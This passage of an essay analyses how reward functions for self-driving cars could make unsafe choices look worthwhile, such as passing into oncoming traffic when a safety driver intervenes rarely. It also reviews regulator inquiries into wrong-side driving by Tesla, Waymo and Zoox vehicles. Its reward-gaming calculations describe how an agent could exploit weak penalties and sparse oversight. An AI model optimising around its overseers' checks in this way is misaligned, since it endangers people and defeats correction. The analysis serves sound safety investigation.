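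The reward that deducts 100 points per step in the opposite lane has the reverse problem. A 20-second pass loses 20,000 points, enough to keep the car behind the truck, but hitting another vehicle loses only 100. If the car is already on the wrong side at 60 kilometres per hour and needs two more seconds to get back, its discounted score is about −278 for returning safely and −140 for crashing immediately, because a crash ends the trip. A designer who adds a strong lane penalty therefore has to raise the crash penalty too. Knox and colleagues recommend defining and reporting the true reward separately from any shaping, which would let others test whether the crash penalty is adequate without the lane term.

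## Learning in real cars, and the record of wrong-side driving

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a car to stay in its lane by trial and error on a real road. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, they present this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions, on a full-sized autonomous car. In 2007, Martin Riedmiller and others had taught a car to follow a path of GPS points in a place without obstacles, with a reward for staying close to the path. Kendall and colleagues gave their car only one camera image, its speed and its steering angle, with no map or lane position.

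### Eleven trips on a private road

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kilograms, and it drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. A safety driver took control whenever the car left its lane and could no longer recover, then returned it to the middle of the lane for the next trip. A trip ended whenever the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour.

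The learning program was deep deterministic policy gradients, a standard method for actions that vary continuously. Q-learning picks an action by comparing the estimates for all of them, which is impractical for a continuous range of steering angles. This method therefore trains two networks. The critic estimates the action value Q(s, a), and the actor learns to propose the action that the critic rates highest. After each step, the critic moves its estimate towards

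R + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the actor's choice in the next state, and d is 1 if the trip has just ended and 0 otherwise.

To explore, the car added noise to the actor's choice of steering angle and speed:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + θ(μ − xₜ) + σεₜ

Here x is the noise, μ is the value it drifts back to, and ε is a fresh random number at each step. θ sets how fast the noise drifts back, and σ sets how much it varies. Kendall and colleagues first tuned the method in a simulator with θ at 0.6, so 40 per cent of each deviation carried over into the next step. They also had to consider the safety driver, because larger swings let the car try more of the possible actions but are harder for the driver to anticipate.

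After each trip, the program ran 250 training updates, which took about 25 seconds, while the driver repositioned the car. The driver could also erase a trip that had ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as somebody else wanting to use the road.

| Policy | Training trips | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in a 250-metre test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering and speed | – | – | – | 34 |
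| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

For the last row, another network reduced each image to a short list of numbers, and the car learned from those numbers. The car's total training distance was shorter than the test road, and its average training trip was 18 metres.

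The table gives the best result for each method, and 250 metres is a short test. If takeovers came at random once every 83 metres on average, the car would still finish 250 metres without one about one time in 20. The count of 11 trips excludes the simulated driving that Kendall and colleagues had already used to choose the noise levels, the training settings and the rule for ending a trip.

### What the safety driver's reward leaves out

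The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so the total for a trip was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. The reward had no term for crashes, traffic law or staying in the lane, so training relied on the driver's judgement to account for them.

A takeover had no penalty either. It only cost the car the reward it would have earned by driving on, and discounting made that loss small. Kendall and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.9 per step. At a steady speed v, all future driving is then worth

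v + 0.9v + 0.81v + … = 10v

so a takeover costs the car ten steps' worth of driving, however long the rest of the trip would have been.

The Twizy had no truck to pass and couldn't have passed one at 10 kilometres per hour, but the same reward would matter on the road in the truck example. Suppose the truck travels at 20 metres per second and the car passes at 25. Following the truck is worth 10 × 20 = 200. If the pass lasts many steps and the driver takes over after any given step with probability q, passing is worth

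25 / (1 − 0.9(1 − q))

which is above 200 as long as q is below about one in 36. A driver who takes over the moment the car crosses the centre line would keep it in its lane. A driver who waits until an oncoming car appears may intervene on far fewer than one step in 36, and the car would learn to pass.

In the simulator, Kendall and colleagues found that ending trips conservatively led to a better policy, which suggests that a safety driver who takes over readily also helps the car learn better. They name two other limits of the reward. It includes no destination, so the car could avoid hard manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain, which crosses the oncoming traffic. And as the car improves, it has less to learn from, because it might need a takeover only once every 10,000 kilometres.

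### Fleets on public roads

Kendall and colleagues' car changed its policy between trips. Commercial robotaxis also change, but the fixes on record came as software releases. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, noticed in August 2025 that one of its cars had strayed into an opposing lane. It studied driving data from its fleet, released a partial fix in November and updated every vehicle on public roads in December.

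None of the US regulator's documents on wrong-side driving by Tesla, Waymo and Zoox vehicles suggests that a car was trying an action to learn from it. The documents don't describe the training, so they don't show whether the companies used reinforcement learning to choose lanes or, if they did, what they rewarded. We therefore have to judge the incidents mostly by what the cars did.

The safeguards also differ. Tesla relies on the person at the wheel, as Kendall and colleagues relied on their safety driver, but Tesla's driver is a customer on a public road. Waymo and Zoox carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so the software or remote staff must catch a bad choice of lane.

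### The Tesla inquiry

The largest inquiry into wrong-side driving concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened the inquiry on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

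Many of the reports concern red lights, but 22 concern opposing lanes or wrong-way roads. Of these, 18 are complaints, two are media reports and two were filed under a federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes. According to these reports, cars entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. NHTSA notes that some of the cars appeared to change into an opposing lane while giving the driver little notice or chance to intervene.

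One complaint closely resembles the truck example. In vindecoder.site's *2025 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), an owner reports that the car, with FSD engaged on a two-lane road, went round the vehicle in front and into oncoming traffic. The owner jerked the car to the right to avoid a head-on collision. NHTSA later included this complaint in its inquiry. But it is one person's account, and it doesn't give the speed of the vehicle in front. The car may have been passing a slow vehicle to save time, or it may have mistaken a moving vehicle for a parked one.

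In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which raises the count to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and adds violations at railway crossings. For each alleged crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including which signs and lane markings the car had detected, whether they conflicted with the map, and which lane the car planned to enter. NHTSA also asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented the violation.

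Tesla asked for more time on most of the questions. A keyword search of its records had left 8,313 to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), though Tesla said many of the records found had nothing to do with a violation. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February 2026. Tesla also expected to process only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions, so 80 incidents would take eight weeks.

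Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (April 2026) reports that NHTSA and Tesla held a series of meetings on the matter. In early September, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). NHTSA can then close the case, move to a deeper engineering analysis or seek a recall.

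### The recall that named causes

More is known about Zoox's case, because the company looked for the causes itself and reported them. On 26 August 2025, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, partly crossed into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 instances of a vehicle unnecessarily crossing the lane line, partly or fully, at or near an intersection. It recalled the software on 332 vehicles later that month. None of the crossings had led to a collision.

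In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox gives three examples of the root causes:

- mislabelled double-parked vehicles
- unexpected changes of route
- poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic in an intersection

The first is a fault in perception. A car that mistakes a vehicle waiting at a light for a double-parked one may cross the centre line to go round it. The second is a fault in route planning. A car that receives a new route halfway through an intersection may have to turn from the wrong position.

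The last one is more relevant to rewards, because the car crossed the line while trying to obey another rule. The simulated cars that Sisask et al. trained similarly used the oncoming lane to avoid a penalty for crossing a stop line on red. Suppose a planner subtracts 3 points for each second the car blocks an intersection and 2 points for each second it spends across the centre line. Waiting in the intersection for 10 seconds loses 30 points, and edging across the line for 5 seconds loses 10, so the car edges across. Zoox doesn't report whether its software weighed the rules this way, and "poorly executed" could equally mean that the car steered badly while following a sound plan.

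The calculation in that example doesn't require learning. Engineers can write the penalties by hand into a program that compares possible paths, and the car will take the oncoming lane for the same reason as an agent trained on a badly weighted reward. Even if investigators find that a car crossed the line because its software gave more weight to something else, that doesn't show that reinforcement learning was involved.

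### Waymo in the wrong lane

NHTSA had looked at wrong-side driving by Waymo's robotaxis a year earlier. It opened an inquiry in May 2024 after 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, involving a fleet of about 444 vehicles. The inquiry focused mostly on collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, but NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) also mentions Waymos driving in opposing lanes with oncoming traffic nearby. NHTSA learned of such cases from public reports rather than Waymo's crash reports, as one would expect for incidents without a collision.

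The following month, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain how it decides when a car may use an opposing lane that would be off limits if its normal lane were clear. NHTSA thereby recognised that a robotaxi sometimes needs that lane, as it does to pass the broken-down vehicle in the lane-charge example, so an inquiry can't treat every entry into the oncoming lane as a fault.

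NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without further action, citing its analysis of the data and two recalls (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then it had found 367 reports, 109 of which involved crashes. One crash caused an injury. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the recalls improved how the cars respond to objects such as chains and gates. The recalls don't explain why any of the cars were in opposing lanes.

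Two more cases became public in 2026. In June, a driver in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, filmed a Waymo to the left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) reports that traffic was heavy and that the Waymo cut in front of the driver to get back into its own lane.

In November, a Waymo in Austin turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla robotaxi, according to a passenger in the Tesla quoted in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). The Tesla couldn't back away because a second Waymo had pulled up behind it.

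The Inglewood car could save time by moving left of the queue and merging back further on, like the car in the truck example. But it would drive the same way if it had mistaken the queue for parked vehicles. The Austin car turned straight into a lane where another car was facing it, which saved no time. It seems more likely to have confused the lanes. Neither report gives a cause from Waymo or NHTSA.

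Waymo's 2026 recalls were for other faults. In June, it recalled 3,871 driving systems because the cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and "continue driving at speed", according to NHTSA's recall notice. In November, California authorities declared an immediate danger to public safety after three robotaxis entered a closed construction site and another tried to get round police cars. Waymo suspended freeway rides across the country, according to the Hebrew news report *איבדו שליטה* (Adelson, 2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles later that month because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

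### Why the counts give no rate

Estimating how often self-driving cars drive on the wrong side of the road requires a count that includes most of the incidents and the number of miles driven. No company has published both.

| Fleet | Known wrong-side cases | Who found them | Published exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 22 reports by October 2025 | Mostly owners | More than 10 billion miles worldwide by May 2026 |
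| Waymo | A few public reports | Mostly bystanders | 271 million miles by November 2026 |
| Zoox | 62 unnecessary line crossings in 14 weeks | The company | 332 vehicles, no mileage |

Zoox had about one line crossing for every five vehicles, and Tesla had one report for every 131,000. Zoox searched its own fleet's data and counted even partial crossings, while a Tesla was counted only if somebody noticed what it did and complained, or if the press or a crash report mentioned it. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that a Zoox is tens of thousands of times more likely to stray.

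The mileage figures don't solve this problem. Sina cites Tesla's figure of more than 10 billion miles with FSD. Dividing that by the 80 reports in NHTSA's December letter gives one report per 125 million miles, but the reports come from one country and end in 2025, while the mileage is worldwide and runs into 2026. Critics also object that many FSD miles are on motorways, where driving is simpler. A motorway with a central barrier has no oncoming lane to enter, so miles driven on one should not count when estimating how often a car ends up in the oncoming lane.

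A single case reveals little about how often Waymo's cars enter the oncoming lane, because the fleet drives so many miles. In a document on a separate inquiry, NHTSA puts the fleet's driving in 2025 at about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a fault that sent a car into the oncoming lane once every million miles would occur about twice a week, and bystanders would film only some of these cases. Two publicly reported cases in six months, one filmed and one photographed, are compatible with a rate well above or well below one per million miles.

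Alvarez also cites Waymo's own finding that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. This is strong evidence of the fleet's overall safety, but its cars could still, on rare occasions, drive on the wrong side of the road, because most entries into the oncoming lane end without a crash.

The absence of crashes in Zoox's 62 crossings is weak evidence of safety. If one crossing in 1,000 ended in a collision, as in the truck example, the chance of 62 crossings without one would be 94 per cent. Even if one in 21 did, the chance would be about 5 per cent. The crossings were also very different from a pass at full speed, since some were partial and some ended with the car standing still.

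### Five possible causes

A car can end up on the wrong side because it misperceives the road, has a wrong map, follows a bad route, copies what people do, or gives too much weight to saving time. The table lists the evidence that would point to each cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Official finding in a wrong-side case |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car misread a line, a sign or another vehicle | Yes, by Zoox |
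| Map | The stored lanes differ from the real ones | None |
| Route planning | The route changed just before the crossing | Yes, by Zoox |
| Imitation | Human drivers cross at the same places about as often | None |
| Preference for speed | The car read the road correctly and crossed more often when it saved more time | None |

Exploration is an unlikely sixth cause. Random trials would scatter incidents over many places, but several of the red-light incidents in the Tesla inquiry happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla then took action to address the problem there, so a fault in the map or the position of the lights seems more likely than a faulty reward, which would affect driving everywhere. This evidence concerns only red lights, and nobody has shown a similar cluster for opposing lanes.

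Perception failure is the best-supported explanation across the industry. NHTSA described such a failure in its second inquiry into FSD, which covers crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its cameras had poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact (NHTSA, 2026). In other crashes, identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. It has made no comparable finding about opposing lanes.

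Some of the red-light incidents look more like wrong decisions. NHTSA reports that at least some of the Teslas stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was red. According to Sina, investigators concluded from this that the fault may lie in the decision rather than the cameras. NHTSA's opening document doesn't draw that conclusion, and it also mentions complaints that the car failed to detect or display the right signal. A car can stop for a red light and still misread the light a few seconds later.

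A Waymo also stopped for a school bus in 2025 and then drove round it, past its extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. NHTSA's account describes each turn the car made but doesn't explain why it made them. The car may have failed to recognise that the bus was letting children off, or recognised this and gone ahead because waiting scored worse.

Imitation can produce the same behaviour as a preference for speed, so it is easy to overlook as a cause. People drive round delivery vans and double-parked cars every day, often over a solid line, to save time. A car trained to copy them would learn to cross the line in similar situations without any reward for speed. It could also copy them badly, for example by crossing when the view ahead is blocked, because its training data didn't show what the human driver could see.

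The most direct allegation of hurrying is that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that makes this allegation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes in a fleet of about 1,000. If the allegation is true, a reward for progress could explain it, but the cars could also have missed the signs or copied drivers who ignore them.

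Fatal crossings aren't necessarily choices either. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed the central strip of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla's data show that driver assistance was engaged. But crossing a median saves no time, so the car more plausibly lost control or failed to follow the road than took a shortcut.

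So far, perception and routing are the only causes of wrong-side driving that a company has itself identified, and it did so for one small fleet. No public investigation has identified a reward function as the cause. This is weak evidence that rewards are harmless, because NHTSA has asked Tesla and Waymo in detail about sensors, maps, warnings, software changes and mileage, but not specifically about the reward, its weights or the training method. Both companies do have to state the causes of the behaviour, so either could name the reward if its engineers had traced the problem to it.

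### How to test for a faulty reward

The timelines that NHTSA requested from Tesla are a good start because they show what the car perceived alongside what it planned. Suppose a log shows that the car correctly identified a double yellow line and an oncoming vehicle, and that what it perceived matched its map, but it still planned a path into the opposing lane. That would largely rule out perception and mapping errors, leaving a bad route, imitation or a preference for speed as possible causes.

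The next step is to compare cases where crossing the line would save different amounts of time. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 short queues, where going round would save 5 seconds, and crosses the line at 2 of them. It also meets 10,000 long queues, where going round would save a minute, and crosses at 40. A preference for speed would produce this pattern, but so could mistaking queues for parked vehicles, since long queues stand still for longer, or imitating human drivers, who are also more tempted by long queues. Investigators would have to repeat the comparison using only cases in which the car had labelled every vehicle correctly, and then compare the results with how often people cross at the same places.

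Only the company can do the decisive test. If the software scores several possible paths and takes the best, engineers can replay the recorded situation with less weight on progress and see whether the car stays in its lane. If a learned policy chooses the path directly, they have to retrain it several times with a different reward, because two training runs on the same reward can also differ. If the original policy crossed the line in 40 of the replayed cases, and policies trained with a higher crash penalty crossed it in 2 or 3, the reward would be a cause, even if nobody had intended the car to hurry.

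If the simulated oncoming drivers give way too readily, a higher crash penalty will change little, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the reward is not at fault. They would have to report how often crossings ended in a crash in the simulator, the crash penalty, and the value of the time saved. With these numbers, an outsider could repeat the calculation from the truck example for a real car.

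The public may not see all of Tesla's answers, because NHTSA allows the company to request confidential treatment for parts of them and file a redacted version. Lambert reports that Tesla's data on the New Jersey crash are already redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same problem with three other deaths. The public can learn that a driver-assistance system was on, but little about what it did.
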